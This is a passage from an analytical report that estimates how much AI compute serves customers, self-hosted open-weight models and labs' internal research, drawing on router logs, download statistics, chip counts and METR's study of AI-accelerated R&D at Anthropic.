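OpenRouter carried a small share of AI use in 2025. Demirer and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter, about as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a talk show, estimated that OpenRouter handled 1 to 2% of the world's tokens in February 2026.

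It could be larger now. Google's model APIs were processing about 320 trillion tokens a week in October, so OpenRouter's 210 trillion is roughly two thirds of that. But China's June figure comes to 3,500 trillion a week. Adding just these two totals gives

210 ÷ (320 + 3,500) = 5.5%.

This is close to an upper limit because the denominator leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as any growth in China since June. The limit is higher if the Chinese figure includes a lot of use inside the labs.

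Compared with a seller of expensive models, OpenRouter is smaller in dollars than in tokens. Asplund estimates that its revenue was running at $140 million a year in July 2026. If that all comes from the 5.5% fee, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through the platform. This is less than half the estimate for Bedrock two months earlier, and about 4% of what Anthropic was earning in the third quarter.

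### Reweighting a one-third share

Pollsters who interview too many young people correct for it by giving each age group its true weight in the population. The same method works here. If channel i carries a fraction w of all hosted tokens, and a fraction o of its tokens are open-weight, then

open-weight share of hosted tokens = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + wₙoₙ.

The example below starts from the 2025 study's one-third share and covers hosted use outside China. All the other numbers are invented because nobody publishes the real ones.

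| Channel | Share of hosted tokens | Open-weight share within it | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing platforms | 2% | 33% | 0.7 |
| Specialist hosts of open-weight models | 5% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Developers' own APIs | 38% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Consumer apps | 30% | 2% | 0.6 |
| All hosted use | 100% | | 10.7 |

Open-weight models account for one third of tokens on the router but about 11% of all hosted tokens. If their share on the router doubled to two thirds and nothing else changed, their share of all hosted tokens would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

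The specialist hosts matter far more. If they carried 15% of hosted tokens, taking the extra ten points from developers' own APIs, the open-weight share would be about 20%. That is plausible, since Fireworks alone claims more than half as many tokens a day as Google's model APIs. Including China could also raise the share. If China had half of the world's hosted tokens and 40% of China's were open-weight, the 11% would become 25%. The correction is therefore large for the countries where most of OpenRouter's customers are, but might be quite small for the world as a whole. Tunguz, an investor who analyses the platform's rankings, also describes open models as still a fraction of overall inference.

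The narrow definition of the outside share counts none of this 11%. The broad definition counts the part that runs on servers of companies other than the models' developers, which is at most 8.2 percentage points: 5.0 from specialist hosts, 2.5 from cloud providers and up to 0.7 from routers. The rest runs on the developers' own APIs and apps.

### What the logs can still support

A biased sample can show a trend reliably if the bias stays the same, but that is doubtful for a platform that grew 29-fold in a year, because its new customers may be very different from its old ones. However, Vercel's gateway, which has its own customers, also recorded a rising open-weight share in summer 2026. Hosted open-weight use almost certainly grew relative to closed models among developers who use routers, though its share of the whole market is unknown.

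The logs are better evidence of how customers switch models, because switching on a router often requires changing only a name in the software. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly took use from older versions of Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without immediately taking use from other models, which suggests that customers were giving them new work. Turnover was fast, and none of the ten most used models of December 2025 existed in February. Even in the groups of early users who stayed longest, only about 40% were still using the same model five months later.

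The two studies measured different responses to price. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model from day to day and found that a 10% price cut increased use by slightly more than 10%. Both findings can be true because customers care which model they get but have less reason to care who runs it. A host of an open-weight model can therefore lose customers quickly over price without the developer noticing, since those customers are still using the same model.

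The logs also show roughly what people use models for. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over half by November. Demirer and colleagues found nearly the same share, but they used OpenRouter's own task labels, so their result isn't an independent check on the classifier. The finding that roleplay made up half of open-weight tokens also depends on those labels. It describes 2025, and traffic has since grown 29-fold, which may have changed the mix completely.

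## Estimating self-hosted open-weight use from downloads, surveys and chips

Self-hosting lies outside customer feedback under both the narrow and the broad definition, and no router or host logs its tokens. Outsiders can try to estimate it from model downloads, from what firms and scientists report using, or from the number of AI chips that remain after subtracting those held by known users. Only the chip method gives even a rough estimate of volume, and its range is very wide.

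### What a download is

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models. Because one model can consist of dozens of files, the site counts requests for only selected files to avoid inflating the model's download total, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. By default, it counts requests for a short file such as config.json, which lists the model's settings. Every request for that file counts, even one that asks for information about the file without fetching it. The count can therefore include programs that never receive the weights, and it may miss programs that fetch only the weights.

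Hugging Face counts repeat downloads of a model separately. *Datasets Download Stats* explains that the site treats everything one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, but the site's rules for models include no such step. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user asked why a private model that nobody had used showed 11 downloads. The reply confirmed that Hugging Face's own demonstration service raised the counter whenever it loaded a model.

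Suppose two companies each run the same model on 50 servers. The first company's servers start afresh every night and request the settings file each time, which adds 18,250 downloads a year. The second company copies the weights to its own storage once and answers a million requests a day from that copy. It adds only one download, though it may well use the model more.

Automated tests also inflate download counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads a small old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test new code. Hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that coding agents have become another source of traffic.

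Download counts also miss some use. Cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models, and many people, particularly in China, download from other sites such as ModelScope. People also compress models to fit on smaller machines, or fine-tune them, and upload the results under new names. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. By the summer, the number of derived models had reached 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Counting only downloads of Alibaba's own uploads would leave out all of these derived models.

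### What the download studies found

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to its internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For many results, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because they think old software causes most of those. This filter probably removes many downloads that don't reflect real use, but it would also remove some that do, such as those by a hospital that has relied on the same model for two years.

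The corrections change the results substantially. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cites figures from the study's public dashboard, which uses the less precise public counts. On the dashboard, Chinese developers had 2.7 billion downloads of popular new models, or 44.2% of the total, which implies about 6.1 billion downloads overall. That is nearly three times the study's total for all models over five years. In the study itself, China's share of downloads of new models was 17.1%.

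Another problem is that most of these downloads have nothing to do with chatbots or agents. Text-generating models made up only about a fifth of the 2025 downloads in the study's sample of popular models. Many of the other downloads were of image generators, or small models that sort text or turn it into numbers for a search engine. The median downloaded model in 2025 had just 406 million weights.

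*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) avoids this problem by tracking only about 1,500 language models. Cumulative downloads of these models reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about 75% of these downloads.

The sixfold rise probably overstates growth. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later months, so some of the increase may be the kind of noise they filtered out of the earlier data. Their report also gives a total of over 3 billion downloads for the same models and period, perhaps because that figure is unfiltered.

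| Source | Period | Models | Downloads | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | June 2020 to August 2025 | 851,000, of all kinds | 2.2 billion | One per user per day |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | 2.04 billion | Spikes removed up to July 2025 |
| Public dashboard, in The Decoder | 2025 | Popular new models | About 6.1 billion | No removal of repeat users |

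Small models dominate downloads partly because testing them takes little computing power. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. To compare models more fairly, they divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's larger open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, had about 20 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model six months after release.

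Even 50 times as many downloads need not mean more computing. If every download leads to the same number of tokens, and both models use all their weights for each token, the larger model still needs over five times as much arithmetic in total:

400 ÷ (1.5 × 50) = 5.3.

Longpre and colleagues call filtered downloads by far the most reliable measure of how widely people adopt open models. Lambert and Brand find that downloads and other usage data show the same trends. Both claims are about which models are popular, and even popularity in downloads only loosely matches popularity in use. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27% of the open-weight tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data within about a month, without a comparable number of downloads.

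Download counts don't show how much people use open-weight models. Qwen and the eight next largest developers had about 225 million downloads in February 2026. If one download in a hundred kept one H100 running for the month, self-hosting would use 2.2 million H100s, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The download data are equally consistent with one in ten thousand, which would require only about 22,000.

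### Surveys and the difference between adoption and volume

A survey could ask firms whether they self-host models and how much of their work they run that way, but the available figures mostly measure something else. Hugging Face reports that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on its site. A company might open an account to publish its own models, try others, or run one in production.

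Menlo Ventures, which estimates developers' shares of the business AI market, has invested in Anthropic. An investor in a closed developer has a reason to prefer a low open-weight share, just as Hugging Face has a reason to prefer a high one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) agrees with Menlo's ranking of Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third, but does not take its market shares at face value. Longpre and colleagues also cite independent work by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, in which closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Self-hosting earns developers nothing, so it would barely affect the revenue figure.

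The best independent evidence on adoption covers scientists. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers name in their papers. Among papers that used several model families, open-weight models made up 59.3% of the uses. Many of those papers compare a long list of models, so papers that used a single family are a better guide to what researchers choose. Qwen accounted for 22.0% of single-family papers and 49.9% of those that used an open-weight model, which implies that about 44% of single-family papers used an open-weight model.

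That is a high share, but scientists often need the weights themselves, for instance to study how a model works or to let others repeat an experiment exactly. Most businesses have less need for them. Some of the researchers presumably also used a hosting company. Each paper counts once, regardless of how much its researchers used the model.

The same problem would affect even a perfect survey of firms. Suppose four out of ten firms self-host, each for a quarter of the tokens it uses. If all ten use the same number of tokens, 10% of the total is self-hosted. But if one firm uses as many as the other nine combined, the share is 17% when that firm self-hosts and 6% when it doesn't. The survey would show 40% adoption in all three cases.

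Surveys show that open-weight models are common, particularly in research. But none of these sources gives the fraction of firms that self-host or the share of their work done with self-hosted models, so the surveys provide little evidence of how many tokens open-weight models produce.

### Subtracting the chips with known users

The third method starts with all the world's AI chips and subtracts those whose use is known. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Companies need time to install chips, so not all of these were running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, or about 12 million if it takes two.

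On these figures, OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute for research, training and inference combined. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

The subtraction should be by user, not by owner, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Subtracting both OpenAI's use and the fleets of the cloud companies that supply it would remove the same chips twice. For example, CoreWeave, a cloud company, had about 780,000 working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but Microsoft and OpenAI were among its biggest customers.

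Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own figure for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | An OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power |
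| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Known data centres |

The OpenAI estimate is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the power that each type of Nvidia chip draws once installed. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gave a similar figure of 1.64 million chips.

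The DeepMind estimate depends much more on judgment. Google has said that about half its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, so

DeepMind's share = (0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

of Google's 3.4 million working H100-equivalents. The real share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

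Together the five labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world total if that total is 16 million, or 51% if it is 12 million. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the combined 90% range is roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million. The range is probably a bit wider because the DeepMind and Meta figures share an assumption about installation times.

Some other large uses are known well enough to subtract. Google's internal work outside DeepMind took about 0.7 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's assumptions, and Meta's recommenders and other core business took about 0.8 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership estimates puts Tesla's use for training at 120,000 H100-equivalents. It also estimates that China has about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips from official sales and 300,000 to 1.6 million from smuggling.

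| Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | One-quarter lag | Two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|
| All working AI chips | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Five leading labs | −6.1 | −6.1 |
| Google's other internal uses | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Meta's recommenders and other core business | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Tesla | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Nvidia chips in China, low estimate | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Remainder | 7.6 | 3.6 |

The second column subtracts slightly too much, because a longer lag would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta.

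### From the remainder to a plausible range

The remainder gives an upper bound of 7.6 million H100-equivalents for self-hosting outside China, or nearly half the world's AI compute. But a great many other things have to fit into it:

- Smaller developers train and run their own models, including the internal labs at Microsoft and Amazon.
- Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might take around 0.4 million H100-equivalents.
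- Companies such as Fireworks host open-weight models.
- Cloud customers rent chips to train models of their own.
- Other firms generate video, images and speech, or recommend products and posts.
- Scientists and engineers use chips for biology and robotics.

Epoch AI names several of these as likely candidates but does not attempt a breakdown.

Ownership data give a tighter limit on the computing power of self-hosters who own their hardware. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the same share applies to working chips, everyone else owned about 4.6 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting SpaceXAI's data centres, CoreWeave, Tesla and the low estimate for China leaves about 2.5 million. Smaller cloud companies may own more than half of these, so self-hosters probably own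 well under 2 million.

Self-hosters can also rent chips. In the chip data, a bank that rents Amazon's chips to run Qwen looks the same as a start-up that rents them to train a video model.

Getting from the upper bound to an estimate therefore takes two assumptions. Suppose that 10 to 40% of the remainder runs open-weight language models, and that a quarter to three quarters of this is self-hosted. Then

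lowest: 3.6 million × 10% × 25% = 0.09 million,

highest: 7.6 million × 40% × 75% = 2.3 million.

The percentages are guesses, but they can be checked against the cost of the chips they imply. At $2 per chip-hour, 2.3 million H100s would cost about $40 billion a year, nearly two and a half times OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. That seems too much for users who often choose open-weight models to save money. One million H100s would cost $17.5 billion a year, slightly more than OpenAI's bill, and is a more believable upper limit. A plausible range is therefore 100,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1 to 8% of the world's AI compute.

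Self-hosting would make up a larger share of AI use than of compute, because much of the world's compute goes to training and research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If all five labs did the same, they had about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for inference. If we count only these and the self-hosted chips, self-hosting would account for 3 to 25% of the total. Including other developers and hosts would lower both figures.

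But a chip set aside for a model isn't always in use. Epoch AI counts the capacity available to each developer and does not estimate how much of it is used. A law firm might keep a server running all day for a few dozen questions, while a lab can fill its chips with requests from around the world. If each self-hosted chip did a third as much work as a lab's chip, self-hosting would account for only 1 to 10% of the arithmetic.

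The ceiling may also fall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute about fourfold a year, while the world's total has grown about threefold. If that continued, their combined share would double in two and a half years and leave a much smaller share for everyone else, though self-hosting could still grow in absolute terms.

### Laptops, phones and Chinese chips

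Epoch AI's totals cover chips in data centres, so they leave out models running on laptops and phones. Some evidence suggests that laptop use is common. In Longpre and colleagues' data, an account that repackages models for LM Studio had 16.4% of the downloads of new models, and a similar account for Apple computers had 2.6%.

Running open-weight models on laptops probably takes little computing power. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025. Even if each of them ran 100,000 tokens a day on a laptop, they would total 1.3 trillion a day, about 3% of the traffic on Google's model APIs in October 2026. About 1,200 H100s at 20% utilisation could process that many tokens with a model of 8 billion weights.

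Phones are harder to classify. A phone's maker usually chooses the model that comes with it, so the buyer is the maker's customer, even if the model's output never leaves the phone. An open-weight model that someone installs on a phone is self-hosted, as it would be on a laptop. But phones can run only small models, and a billion phones each writing 1,000 tokens a day with a model of 3 billion weights would do only as much computing as about 350 H100s.

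China could change the estimate much more. It had at least 0.7 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips. If the higher smuggling estimate is right, it had 2 million, and the extra 1.3 million are wrongly counted in the remainder for the rest of the world. China also had Huawei's Ascend chips, which Epoch AI assigns entirely to Chinese customers, and Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

Officials reported that China used 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025. At the earlier figure of 1,000 tokens per second for an H100, this would take about 1.2 million chips, which is within the estimated range for China's Nvidia chips. This is only a rough check, because many of the tokens may have been cached and the chips also had to train models. More importantly, the official total doesn't separate out tokens from models that users ran themselves. If a tenth of China's Nvidia chips served self-hosted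 models, they would add 70,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents to the estimate for the rest of the world.

### Where the methods disagree

The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than 1 billion weights accounted for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, which suggests millions of small experiments and simple tools. But the chips in the remainder are mostly powerful data-centre hardware, which is better suited to large models. Both patterns could be real, because a few hundred organisations running large models around the clock would barely affect the download count but could do most of the computing.

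Lambert and Brand's count of cumulative downloads rose sixfold in a year, while the world's AI compute roughly tripled. If self-hosting had also grown sixfold, its share of compute would have roughly doubled. The change in Lambert and Brand's filter makes sixfold growth doubtful, and an automated test that downloads a tiny model uses almost no compute.

The scientific papers indicate an open-weight share of 44% or more, far above the chip estimate for self-hosting. The gap is at least partly because the figure from papers includes hosted models and gives small and large projects the same weight. The chip estimate is the best basis for estimating the size of the outside share, and downloads are weak evidence about which models people run.

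Most of the uncertainty comes from the two assumptions about how the remainder is used, so more accurate chip counts would not help much. Even if we knew the remainder was exactly 7.6 million, those assumptions would still give anything from 0.2 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, a twelvefold range. If we knew that 20% of the remainder runs open-weight models and that half of this is self-hosted, the estimate would be 0.4 to 0.8 million, even with the present uncertainty about the number of chips. The most useful new evidence would therefore be a survey of a few hundred large buyers and renters of chips, sampled by fleet size, on how many chip-hours they use to run open-weight models.

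## Will internal use outgrow customer use?

If OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding compute faster than the rest of the world does, the outside share will depend less on self-hosting and more on what labs do with their own chips. The case for expecting more internal use has four steps:

1. AI makes research at the labs faster.
2. Labs put their compute where it earns the highest return.
3. The return on research rises as AI improves.
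4. Internal use therefore grows faster than sales to customers.

There is now decent evidence that AI makes research faster, at least at Anthropic. It is much less certain that internal use will outgrow customer use, because better AI also attracts customers.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

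METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

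METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes helped in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

Anthropic's redactions mean the public has to take much of this on trust, but the company's own numbers were similar. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

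Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might have settled what the disputed 12% figure for AI-driven R&D actually measures.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

For overall progress to double, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

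Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better software, which gets more out of the same compute. If capability growth has doubled and only software has sped up, software must be improving more than twice as fast as before. For example, if software supplied half of the earlier growth, it would have to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

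Software progress in turn needs both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour when experiment compute is fixed. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which is surprisingly close. But such reports have a poor record. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. When Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts a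 gain as fourfold only if the company would be indifferent between having the AI and having technical staff who worked without it but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

None of these figures measures how much compute the agents use. A researcher could become ten times as fast by making a few well-chosen requests or by running a thousand agents all night.

### AI, or more compute for experiments?

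Tadepalli argues that METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration. Suppose, in his labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 model, that AI doubles what researchers get done while R&D compute stays the same. Progress then speeds up by

2^0.55 = 1.46.

Each extra chip for experiments is now worth 46% more than before, because there are more ideas to test. A lab that buys chips until the last one only just pays for itself will therefore buy more. If the price of chips doesn't change, it stops when R&D compute has doubled too, and progress has sped up by

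2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2.

Labour accounts for 55% of that doubling and compute for 45%, measured on a logarithmic scale. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra R&D compute. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments could still grow faster. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who described staff as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The argument is weakest in its assumption about price. If each doubling of R&D compute made further compute 2.5 times as expensive, the lab would buy far less of it, and AI would keep about 80% of the credit it shares with compute.

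Tadepalli's result comes from a model of what a sensible lab would do. Testing it would require figures for how fast Anthropic's experiment compute grew before and after October 2025, because compute that kept growing at its old rate can't explain a change of pace. The disagreement is also partly about how much to credit to compute and how much to AI, since the extra experiments may have been worth running only because AI had made them easy to prepare.

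The model assumes that labs put compute where the return is highest. Anthropic's accounts fit this, since its spending on R&D compute in early 2026 was roughly twice the 2025 rate or more. But the highest return isn't always in research. OpenAI's R&D share was 74% in 2024 and about half in 2025, so it seems to have moved compute towards customers. Part of that change may come from differences between the two estimates, particularly in how they treat Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models.

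More R&D compute also needn't mean more internal AI use, since the extra money could go on training runs.

### Does research keep paying more?

Some of Anthropic's internal tests suggest that AI is becoming more useful for research. In one test, described by Tom's Hardware, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the then-unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers also merge eight times as much code as they did before 2026, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

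There are several reasons to expect returns to fall instead. Ideas become harder to find, so the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra's estimate already allows for this. A team that can write and debug an experiment in hours also still has to wait for cluster time, power and clean data, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*.

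Progress in software may also depend on growth in compute. Epoch AI notes that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few changes that help more at larger training scales. If so, a lab couldn't sustain the pace of progress by having agents search for ideas on a fixed number of chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a similar dependence into a formal model. It uses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The model treats the two growth rates as proportional, so slower growth in compute means slower growth in time horizons. METR's finding fits this model poorly, because progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli's explanation would resolve much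 of the conflict, since it attributes part of the doubling to compute used for purposes other than training.

Internal use will grow faster than customer use only if the return on research rises faster than the return on sales. Even if the return on research keeps rising, the return on sales might rise too, because a model that is better at writing training code is usually better at writing a customer's code. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

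### Forecasts and how they have done

Anthropic expects AI to do more of the work of building future AI. Dario Amodei argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In its prospectus, which Cotra quotes, the company says it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automation rather than from compute or other inputs. Tadepalli's argument is therefore relevant to judging whether Anthropic has met it.

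The best-known forecast of how labs will divide their compute is AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. It projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it will grow 1.5-fold. At that rate, the company's compute would grow about 40-fold in three years. The *Compute Forecast* also projects that a smaller share of that compute will go to pre-training and serving customers, and a larger share to post-training, synthetic data and internal deployment.

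A shift toward internal use needn't reduce the compute serving customers. If their share halved while total compute grew 40-fold, the compute serving them would grow 20-fold. The narrow definition would count only part of the shift as outside use, because it leaves out rollouts and synthetic data.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised its compute projection by over 40% between February and July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) gives an unverified revenue forecast that would mean growth of about 2.8-fold a year from 2025. Neither projection separates research from inference, so they are better evidence of how fast OpenAI will grow than of who will use its chips.

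Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's ratings of its own research and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. His projection is about who does the research, which could take a lot of compute or a little.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: leading lab's compute | 3.4-fold a year | About fourfold at OpenAI and Anthropic |
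| AI 2027: world's AI compute | 2.25-fold a year | About threefold |
| AI 2027: use of compute | Shift from customers to internal work | Apparently so at Anthropic in 2026, the reverse at OpenAI in 2025 |
| Greenblatt: speed-up of AI progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic |
| OpenAI: cash burn in 2026 | About $25 billion | On course for $45 billion |

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives Greenblatt's forecast and thinks progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Greenblatt could still be nearly right, since 1.3 is at the low end of what METR considers possible.

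OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% above its earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It had once expected to burn that much in 2028, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (2026).

These forecasters mostly underestimated growth, which is a reason to take fast growth in internal use seriously. But the only forecast in the table about how compute would be divided has a mixed record.

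### When internal use would catch up

Let E be external use, which serves customers, and I internal use, with yearly growth factors gE and gI. After t years they are E × gE^t and I × gI^t. Setting these equal and solving for t gives the crossing time:

t = ln(E/I) ÷ ln(gI/gE).

For given starting levels, the time until internal use overtakes customer use depends only on the ratio of their growth factors. If customer use triples each year and internal use grows sixfold, internal use takes the lead at the same time as it would if customer use stayed flat and internal use doubled each year.

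Anthropic's figures for July 2026 may imply that customer use was 3.6 times internal use (E/I = 3.6), counting only AI-driven R&D as internal. If internal use grows twice as fast as customer use, it catches up in 1.8 years, around May 2028. If it grows three times as fast, it catches up in 1.2 years, around September 2027.

| Starting E/I | gI/gE = 1.25 | gI/gE = 1.5 | gI/gE = 2 | gI/gE = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
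| 1.3 | 1.2 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |
| 3.6 | 5.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 5.6 | 7.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 9.5 | 10.1 years | 5.6 years | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |

All four starting values are compatible with what Anthropic has published. When internal use grows twice as fast as customer use, doubling the starting ratio delays the crossing by exactly one year, so even a large error in today's ratio changes the date only slightly. Errors in the growth rates matter more. If gI/gE is 1.25 instead of 2, the crossing moves from 2028 to 2032, and if it is 1 or less, internal use never catches up.

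Growth over a few months is a poor guide to long-term growth. Token use in Google's developer tools rose sixfold from March to May 2026, which would be more than 46,000-fold over a year if it continued. Google's API traffic grew at about 3.5-fold a year between May and October. If internal use grew at double that rate, about 7-fold a year, and customer use started at 9 times internal use, internal use would overtake customer use at Google in a little over three years.

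Anthropic's accounts over a full year allow a rough estimate of whether internal use is outgrowing customer use. In the third quarter of 2025, the company had revenue of $1.38 billion and spent $2.05 billion on compute. At a gross margin of 40%, serving customers cost about $0.83 billion, which left $1.22 billion of compute spending for everything else. A year later, revenue was $16.96 billion and compute spending was $9.86 billion, but the margin for that quarter is uncertain. The table below assumes that AI-driven R&D took a constant share of the compute that didn't serve customers.

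| Gross margin, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in serving customers (gE) | Growth in other compute (gI) | gI/gE | Crossing from E/I of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.1 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 years |
| 80% | 4.1 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5 years |
| 70% | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.6 | Never |

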